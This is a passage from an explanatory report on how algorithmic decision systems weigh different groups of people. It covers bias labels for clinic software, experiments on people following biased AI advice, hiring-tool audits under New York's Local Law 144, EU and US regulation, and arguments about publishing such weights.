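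A clinic should respond differently to the two kinds of entry. Reasonable people disagree about when to override a patient's wishes, so a clinic might keep software with an unusual profile and tell patients about it. Few people would defend counting a villager's heart attack at 0.68, and the clinic should fix that if it can. Until then, staff can use the last row to see which patients the software is likely to wrongly pass over.

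### How far people follow biased advice

A label like this helps only if people act on it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) shows what people do when nobody tells them about a bias. In the study, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four qualified résumés were about equally good, so choosing three candidates nearly always meant favouring one pair over the other.

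For high-status jobs, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time without AI advice. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, it favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 45% less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

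The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean picking anyone worse. People might resist more when one candidate is clearly better. But close cases are where a small group weight decides who gets the job or place. Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those in workplace training. Taking the test seemed to increase how often people chose candidates who defied stereotypes, by up to 13%, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

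### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a plain warning helps. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by which colour of cell was more common. An AI helped with the first 60 images and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants then classified 25 more images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

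In the first experiment, 175 students heard either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The two figures mean the same thing, but students who heard the error rate followed fewer of the wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced how much bias people picked up.

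In a third experiment, people who had AI help made more mistakes than people who had none, whether or not they were warned. This suggests that, for a clinic, disclosing a bias on a label is a poor substitute for removing it. The wording still matters, so if the software wrongly passes over 3 of 10 eligible villagers, the label should give that figure rather than the 7 of 10 it correctly selects.

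Anyone could spot the mistakes in these experiments by checking which colour was more common, but a nurse looking at one villager's file has no similar way to spot a mistake. The bias in the experiments concerned tissue samples, and people may respond differently to a warning about race or religion, either taking it more seriously or resenting it.

### Statistics about groups

A more detailed disclosure might help people correct a specific bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave 48 Americans profiles of prisoners and asked whether to grant parole. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers conclude that participants made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. For each participant,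 they calculated the gap between decisions about Black and White prisoners, and between decisions about men and women, on five measures that included accuracy, ignoring which group did better.

All these gaps are hard to compare, because participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts, and luck produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time, about the average in this study, will often get three of four cases right for one group and two of four for the other. The table shows the gap in accuracy between Black and White prisoners, and its last column gives the average gap that luck alone would produce for such a person.

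| Condition | Cases per ethnic group | Reported gap in accuracy | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 8 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With advice and bias chart | 16 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The study by Daish and colleagues gives no good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. The gaps in the table shrink almost exactly as they would by chance, and the accuracy gaps between men and women follow the same pattern, even though the researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter.

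Its other results are more informative. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the version with charts clearly harder to use, scoring its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for advice alone. Even after watching an introductory video, they identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time and its direction only 60% of the time, and someone who misreads the direction will correct for the bias the wrong way.

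The experiment also could not show whether people correct a real bias, because the researchers generated the charts at random and the AI's recommendations were equally good for every group. None of the experiments described here gave people an accurate account of a bias against a group and measured whether they corrected it by the right amount.

### Correcting too much

People could also overcorrect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, warns that efforts to stop people from over-relying on AI may make them discount good advice. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Even a small overcorrection can have a large effect. In the specimen label, the software offers places to villagers at a stated risk of 14% as readily as to townspeople at 10%. The nurse who makes the offers could respond to this in several ways.

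| Risk at which the nurse accepts villagers | Implied weight of a villager |
|---|---|
| 14% (follows the software) | 0.68 |
| 10% (corrects fully) | 1.00 |
| 7% (overcorrects) | 1.48 |

A nurse who knows only that the software is "biased against villagers" cannot choose between 10% and 7%. Even the figure of 0.68 isn't much help without a calculator, so the specimen label gives a range of risks and an action.

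Clinics can also change how the software presents its advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

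The heart clinic could similarly show the nurse "12% risk" without adding "do not offer a place". That would help if the software estimates risk correctly but applies a higher cutoff to villagers. It would not help a villager whose true risk is 24% but whose sparse records produce an estimate of 12%, because the nurse would still see 12%.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

Many systems also explain individual decisions, for example by listing the factors that counted most. The tool that writes the explanation is often a simple model trained to imitate the complex one that made the decision. It can imitate the complex model well for most people but badly for a minority whose cases follow a different pattern.

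*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four popular explanation methods on data from finance, health care, college admissions and the US justice system. How closely the simple model matched the complex one it explained differed significantly between groups of people. Special training methods narrowed these differences in some settings but not all, so the paper recommends telling users about those that remain.

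An average can hide this problem. If the clinic's 400 referrals include 300 townspeople and 100 villagers, the rates on the specimen label give an overall accuracy of 90%. But a nurse who relies on the explanations to catch mistakes would be misled about one townsperson in 20 and one villager in four, and the villagers' decisions are the ones that most need checking.

### Overrides change the weights again

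A label's figures describe the software's recommendations, but staff make the final decisions. If staff overrule the software equally often and for the same reasons in every group, the group weights may barely change. Judges don't seem to be this consistent. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Black defendants received longer sentences, which the review suggests may reflect judges' own bias.

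Overrides can be common enough to matter. *Man and machine* describes a trial in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. If the clinic repaired its software but the nurse still passed over villagers below a 14% risk, a villager's implied weight would stay at 0.68. The label would correctly show equal weights, but villagers would be no better off.

Human judgement can also improve on the software. The same review cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared gender bias on a real recruitment platform when recruiters searched by hand, when AI matched candidates to jobs, and when the two worked together. It concluded that human oversight is important for reducing bias. A rule against overrides would therefore prevent some useful overrides as well as harmful ones.

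A clinic can find out which kind its staff are making by recording each recommendation next to the final decision, with a reason for every override. Goldberg and colleagues propose logging medical AI in its full clinical context, which would make this possible. An auditor could then calculate one weight from the recommendations and another from the places patients were actually offered, and the label could show both. If the weight is 1.00 in the recommendations and 0.68 in the offers, the clinic needs to change how its staff use the software rather than improve the model.

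## What auditors need and what the law requires

A clinic can log and check its software's recommendations at any time, but an outside auditor sees only what the owner chooses or is legally required to share. That may be anything from a short summary on a website to the model itself.

### What each level of access reveals

Suppose the heart clinic's software reports villagers' risk as half its true value because their records are sparse, and it offers a place to anyone it rates at 10% or above. That cutoff corresponds to a true risk of 10% in town and 20% in the villages. A villager's missed heart attack therefore counts 4/9 as much as a townsperson's.

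An auditor with only the published documents would see a single cutoff of 10%, calculate that one missed case is as bad as 9 false alarms, and conclude that the software weighs both groups equally. Documents are more useful when they describe what the software predicts. For example, a statement that the care-management software predicted spending would have been enough for an auditor to question whether spending was a fair proxy for illness.

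An auditor who can submit cases can run paired tests, calculate exchange rates and check a model's self-report against its choices. But a paired test would miss the problem at this clinic, which comes from differences between the real files of villagers and townspeople.

An auditor could detect unequal weighting from decision records that include outcomes. Among untreated patients whom the software rated just below 10%, about 10% of townspeople and 20% of villagers would go on to have heart attacks. If the records also include the nurse's final decisions, the auditor can calculate the weight implied by the decisions of the software and staff together. Some outcomes are never recorded, however. A lender cannot know whether the applicants it would normally refuse would repay unless it approves some of them at random.

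Access to the model and its training data helps an auditor explain a weight. The auditor can look for terms for groups in the code, check what the developers trained the software to predict, and retrain it with a different target. But the clinic's code contains no term for villagers, so an engineer who read every line without seeing any outcomes could still miss the 4/9 weight.

| Access | Weights an auditor can find | Weights an auditor can miss |
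|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Written group weights, and the error cost ratio implied by a stated threshold | Any weight the developer has not noticed or disclosed |
| Submitting cases | Exchange rates, and implied weights that depend on a detail stated in the file | Implied weights caused by a bad proxy or by thin records |
| Decision records with outcomes | Error cost ratios for each group, and implied weights in actual use | Weights for groups the records do not identify, or where nobody knows how much people gain |
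| Model and training data | Written weights, and the causes of implied ones | Implied weights that depend on outcomes or on staff |

### Hiring tools that pass on average

American regulators often compare groups by their selection rates. If software recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact and can prompt an investigation, though it does not prove illegal discrimination. The ratio also does not measure a group weight, because it ignores the applicants' qualifications.

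*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how a vendor can pass this test overall while failing it for particular jobs. The Stanford-led team obtained records from pymetrics, which scores applicants by how they play a set of online games. Its models learn to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics' database. Between December 2018 and December 2022, the models screened about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could not edit or block the research.

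| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, but 25.9% of the applications from Black candidates and 14.7% of those from Asian candidates went to positions with adverse impact on their group. If the screening for those positions had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have passed.

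Chance is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers counted a position only if its gap was statistically significant, and they corrected for having tested hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana illustrates the mechanism with a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. In the table, however, hardly any positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so the many positions with small gaps probably diluted the large gaps more than opposite biases cancelled them out.

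The company had tried to prevent this. It aimed to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. A model that meets this constraint during development can still show adverse impact among the people who later apply.

The researchers also found a harm in the records that comparing racial groups would not detect. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. To see whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, applicants needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total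 rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. An auditor with only one employer's records could not have found this pattern.

The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and its data end in 2022. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not calculate an implied weight. They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. This would be a simple change for any vendor that already has the data.

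### Choosing whom and what to count

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it using impact ratios within the past year. The published results show that choices that look technical have large effects.

The audits must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but they need not cover age or disability. An audit of the language models tested on 177 occupations could therefore omit disabled candidates, the group those models disadvantaged. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

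Missing answers about race or sex create further uncertainty. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 30 applicants did not state their race. If all 30 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.69. If it recommended all 30, the ratio would be 1.15. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports this calculation for New York's published audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios that could be recalculated would be below 0.8. That case assumes that every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. If these applicants resembled the known ones, the share falls to 28%.

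The choice of comparison group can also turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 45% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.75 compared with the first but 0.90 compared with the second. The law requires a comparison with the group that has the highest selection rate, so a correctly calculated ratio cannot exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits. They attribute these mostly to different interpretations of which groups to include, so the cause may have been confusion more than deceit.

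For tools that give scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers may use a much higher cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the women's ratio is 1.00. The 20 highest scorers could still be 15 men and 5 women. If only those 20 get interviews, the women's ratio is 0.33.

An employer can also have each tool audited separately. If a group's impact ratio is 0.85 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the group's overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61, which fails it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, avoids this problem by following candidates through several stages of recruitment.

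### Invented data and flattering explanations

When an employer has too few past decisions, New York lets the auditor use test data, and DCWP sets no standard for that data. Some of the resulting audits are useless. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and another 9% did not make clear what kind of data they used.

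A dishonest vendor could recognise an auditor's test cases, since thousands of nearly identical files are easy to spot, and send them to a version of the software that treats every group alike. To make this harder, the auditor can submit cases through ordinary customer accounts and spread them over several weeks. The auditor can also rerun a sample of real cases from the decision records. Software like that of pymetrics gives the same answer every time, so any difference from the recorded answer would need explaining. With a language model, the auditor would first have to measure how often the model's answers change by chance.

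Organisations can also use explanations to mislead. As described earlier, many systems explain decisions with a simple model that imitates a complex one, and several simple models may imitate it almost equally well. Suppose the clinic's software penalises village postcodes, and villagers also miss more appointments. An explanation based on postcodes might match 92% of the software's decisions, and one based on missed appointments 90%. The clinic could publish the second and truthfully report that it is 90% accurate. Researchers call this fairwashing. An auditor who can submit cases can detect it by changing only the postcode.

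### How well New York's law has worked

Local Law 144 took effect in 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July. Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit, with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each category. At least ten business days before using such a tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses.

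The guidance explicitly allows the kind of pooling that hid the gaps in the pymetrics data. An audit can combine records from several employers, even if they hired for different types of job. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

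Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The researchers could not tell which job the tool was for in 62% of the audits. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the evidence needed to compare years.

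A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. Because employers judge for themselves whether this applies, outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, the situation that *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after. To apply the test, employers must also know how much a score sways their recruiters. In the résumé-screening experiment described earlier, people followed a biased AI's recommendations closely even though they formally made the decision themselves.

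In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

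This may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still contain pooled selection rates unless the city also changed its rules.

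### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists several of these uses, including CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

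Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Their instructions to buyers must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves developers some room to decide that a breakdown by group is unnecessary.

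The Act requires developers to keep a technical file for regulators that describes the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring disclosure of weights. A regulator reading such a file for the care-management software would have learned that the software predicted cost. Patients and doctors would not have seen the file, and it would not have contained the implied weight of 79%, which nobody had measured.

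People significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help an applicant whose file contains an error. It would rarely reveal how the system weighs different groups, because a person's group usually has too small an effect to be a main element of any one decision.

The 2026 amendments removed one obstacle to measuring bias. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which is needed to compare groups directly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that developers of high-risk systems may now process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use these systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, may also do so, but only to prevent risks to health, safety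 or fundamental rights, or unlawful discrimination.

Technical standards are supposed to explain how developers can meet the Act's requirements, but most are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management. Until the others appear, two developers could measure bias in different ways and both believe they comply.

### US federal rules

A rule the US health department issued in January 2024 required developers of the electronic record systems it certifies to give users a list of facts about the predictive tools they supply. The list included each tool's inputs, including any use of characteristics such as race or age, and the available measures of its validity and fairness. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a broader effort to cut regulation. A hospital that wants this information would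 be safer requiring it in the purchase contract than relying on the rule.

A separate 2024 rule bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools, but the rule does not require them to publish what they find. A hospital searching for such inputs could have overlooked the care-management software because it had no input for race.

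Federal purchasing rules address values more directly. An executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. The order discourages agencies from demanding "model weights", which are the model's internal parameters, not the weights it gives to different groups of people.

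In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. These requirements could reveal some deliberate value choices, but they would not reveal a preference that emerged in training without anyone intending it, which appears to be how GPT-4o came to rank lives by nationality.

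Lawsuits can sometimes reveal more than these rules do, because American courts can order companies to hand over records. Dunham describes a Black job seeker's case against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. He says he was turned down for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law. But claims based on unequal results may become harder to bring. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind such claims under scrutiny, and that its effects on future policy are unclear.

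None of these rules makes anyone measure or disclose a group weight.

| Rule | Status | Weights | Accuracy by group | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force, enforced since July 2023 | No | No, only selection or scoring rates | Partly: the characteristics assessed |
| EU AI Act, instructions to buyers | Listed uses from 2 December 2027 | No | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, where appropriate |
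| EU AI Act, technical file for regulators | Listed uses from 2 December 2027 | Partly: what the system optimises | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, explanation to affected people | Covers listed high-risk uses | No, only the main elements of a decision | No | Partly |
| US health record certification | Issued 2024, removal proposed December 2025 | No | Partly: available fairness measures | Yes |
| US health discrimination rule | Issued 2024 | No | No | No, providers check inputs but need not publish them |
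| US federal purchasing order | Issued July 2025 | Partly: deliberate ideological judgements | No | No |

### Audits that begin after the goal is set

The care-management software would have passed even a legally required accuracy check for every group, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this kind of result "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, turns it into a technical target, and gets an auditor's approval for it. They do not accuse auditors of hiding anything; auditors start work after the important choice, what to predict, has been made.

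They propose adding a "power test" to the usual fairness checks. An audit would record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why they thought each proxy represented the real goal. It would also cover who controls the system, who gains or loses from it, and whether people can challenge a decision and get it corrected. It would include the burdens an institution shifts onto others. For instance, a benefits office might save money with software that wrongly flags claims, while claimants spend weeks gathering documents for an appeal.

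Some of this is already in law. The AI Act will require certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights before using them, including which groups the system could harm. But it only encourages them to involve those groups "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu want participation to be mandatory for public systems with serious consequences.

Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) suggests that people affected by AI decisions could help federal agencies choose which systems to buy, and help the national standards institute decide how to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration recruits and trains patients for a similar role in decisions about medicines, including how to design trials and which results to measure. It began to take patients' knowledge seriously after AIDS activists demanded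 a say in drug development.

Lenhart acknowledges that representatives in such programmes can end up attending meetings without being able to change anything. Choosing the representatives is also difficult. A panel of liver patients mostly in their sixties might have seen little wrong with counting only five years of survival.

Early participation is most useful for choices that people can understand without data. A patient representative could have asked why a programme for sick people ranked them by spending, and the developers would have had to answer before building anything. Villagers on the heart clinic's panel could insist that the software predict heart attacks rather than hospital visits. They would be much less likely to foresee that sparse records would halve their risk scores, so the clinic would still need outcome data to detect the problem.

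## Whether the weights should be published

People disadvantaged by a group weight can challenge it only if they know about it. The law seldom requires institutions to disclose these weights, so an institution that has measured them usually decides for itself who sees them. Publication makes challenges possible, but it may also provoke outrage, help people cheat the system or mislead readers about what the numbers mean.

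### What patients are owed

Hospitals and insurers turned patients down long before they had software, and they have argued for decades about how openly to do it. In some countries, national commissions wrote principles for rationing care. Daniels, a philosopher, recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) that a critic found these principles too general and unclear to use in practice. People also disagree, for good reasons, about how much extra priority the worst-off patients deserve and when to add up benefits to different people. He concludes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on a principle.

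*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* lists the four conditions that Daniels and James Sabin set for such a process. An institution must make its decisions and reasons public. The reasons must be relevant, which for Daniels means that fair-minded people would accept them as bearing on how to meet health needs fairly. Patients must be able to challenge a decision, and somebody must enforce the other three conditions. Daniels defends publicity by arguing that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved", because people should not have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the grounds for it.

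Suppose the heart clinic turns down a villager with a 12% risk of heart attack and accepts a townsperson with the same risk. If the villager could see both decisions, the clinic would have to explain the difference. If it explained that it had too few records on villagers, few fair-minded people would accept that as a reason to refuse the place, rather than as a reason to improve the records. Weights that nobody chose will often fail the relevance condition once someone asks for the reasons behind them.

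The framework does not clearly require the clinic to publish a numerical weight. Daniels wants institutions to give reasons for their decisions, but does not ask them to state their principles in advance, because they may work those out only as they face real cases. That suits a committee, whose reasons normally lead to its decisions. With software, staff can sincerely say that they treat everyone equally while the recommendations imply a weight of 0.68. Publishing the reasons without the measured weight would then mislead the villagers.

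Committees and doctors often fail to meet the framework's standards too. Two studies that applied it to intensive care units found weaknesses in publicity and appeals, according to *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit*.

### Who decides how much error to accept

Patients have reason to know a system's decision threshold because choosing it requires a value judgement, although a developer might object that it is only a technical setting. Philosophers of science have discussed such judgements since the 1950s. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose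 of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Setting the clinic's threshold requires the same kind of judgement, since a 10% cutoff treats one missed heart attack as being as bad as 9 false alarms.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to act to others. A test might show that a batch of polio vaccine is very likely free of live virus. That probability could be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will get the vaccine. By this reasoning, the clinic's vendor should report a 12% risk and let the clinic choose the cutoff.

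Rudner had anticipated this objection. To report a probability of 12%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 12%, which again requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a more practical answer. Researchers make many choices before they report anything, and the people who use the results never see most of these choices. In animal studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, researchers must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as significant. For any given experiment, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers.

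The clinic's vendor makes similar choices. Its engineers must decide whether an ambiguous hospital note counts as a heart attack, and whether to discard patients with sparse records, most of whom are villagers. The clinic sees only the estimated risk, "12%," and cannot correct for either choice by moving its cutoff. Jeffrey's proposal is still a good reason to show the risk separately from the recommendation, but the vendor would also have to disclose how it estimated the risk.

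These arguments establish that a threshold contains a value judgement, but not that the public must be told about it. Rudner asks only that scientists be precise about their value judgements instead of making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and a hospital could do that in a private meeting. The case for publication also depends on Daniels's claim that people are entitled to know the grounds for decisions that affect them.

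Software makes this easier in one respect, because somebody has to specify what it predicts and how it uses the prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can therefore make trade-offs between competing values more transparent. They add that this will not happen automatically and depends on suitable legal requirements. For example, the researchers who compared different targets for the care-management software could do so only because a hospital shared its data.

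### Outrage at open trade-offs

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue that societies often obscure how they ration things that people may die without, because choosing openly would offend values that people want to preserve, such as the belief that life is beyond price. If they are right, publishing a hospital's weights could damage those values even if the weights are sensible.

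Psychologists have found that people react badly to such choices. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive as well as difficult to be asked what their children are worth in money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested such reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) with 228 participants, who read about a hospital manager named Robert. In one version, Robert could pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or an equally sick boy of six. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether the decision was quick and easy or slow and difficult. The table shows participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

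| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People thought worse of Robert, a fictional manager, when he thought hard about weighing money against a child's life, even if he saved the child in the end, but they thought better of him for thinking hard about which of two children to save. A hospital that publishes a careful calculation of cost against lives is therefore showing people the kind of deliberation they disliked in Robert, though patients may not respond the same way to a real hospital's figures.

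Two of the paper's other experiments come closer to disclosing group weights. In one, 330 participants set the price of fire insurance for a home in a high-risk neighbourhood. The company needed to charge $1,000 there to make a fair profit, or $430 if it charged the same price everywhere. The researchers then told some participants that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk area. Among participants with liberal views on race, 27 of 52 lowered their price, and the average price fell by $190. Only 11 of the 88 moderates and conservatives did so, and their average fell by $22. Eleven participants raised their price, nine of them conservatives. Disclosing an effect on a group can change decisions, but the change depends on the reader's views on race.

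In the other study, 199 students judged an insurance executive's pricing policy. When the risky towns were mostly Black, racial liberals objected most strongly to using the risk figures. They were no more likely than others to call the figures inaccurate, but they thought the company should not use them even if they were true. An institution that publishes a controversial weight should therefore not expect better statistics to end the argument.

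The best reply to Calabresi and Bobbitt starts from Robert's choice between the two boys. Most group weights weigh one patient's interests against another's, and people seem willing to accept such choices if they are made carefully. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept even trading a sacred value for money when the trade is presented as routine or tragic. That makes openness more bearable, but it also lets institutions disguise a budget cut as a painful choice between patients. A hospital that publishes its weights should say what it would do with any money it saves.

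Calabresi and Bobbitt are also writing about choices that a society has made and would rather not look at. Nobody chose to have the care-management software give less weight to Black patients' illnesses, so hiding this protected no shared value, and outrage about it would have been justified. The case for secrecy is stronger when an institution has deliberately made a defensible trade-off, but then the institution could also explain its reasons.

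### Gaming and trade secrets

Institutions often say that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as behaviour that earns people favourable decisions they do not deserve. They argue that a disclosure can seriously encourage it only under four conditions:

- The system uses an imperfect proxy, which leaves room for manipulation.
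- The disclosure concerns details that people can change.
- Changing those details costs people less than they stand to gain.
- The change improves their score without making them any more eligible.

Suppose a benefits office ranks families for emergency housing and gives points for each night in a shelter and for a disability. A family with somewhere else to stay might spend extra nights in a shelter to collect points, which meets all four conditions. Another family might learn that disability counts and report one it had left off the form, which would raise its score but also make it more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg count such corrections as a benefit of disclosure, and cite research suggesting that openness can make predictions more accurate even when people respond strategically.

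Group weights are harder to game than formulas. A patient who learns that the clinic favours younger people cannot become younger, and a villager who learns of the 0.68 weight could benefit only by giving a false address in town, which the clinic could check. People do sometimes misstate such traits. A doctor who knew which symptom added the most points could also exaggerate it, but that is a reason to withhold the points for each symptom, not the weight given to villagers.

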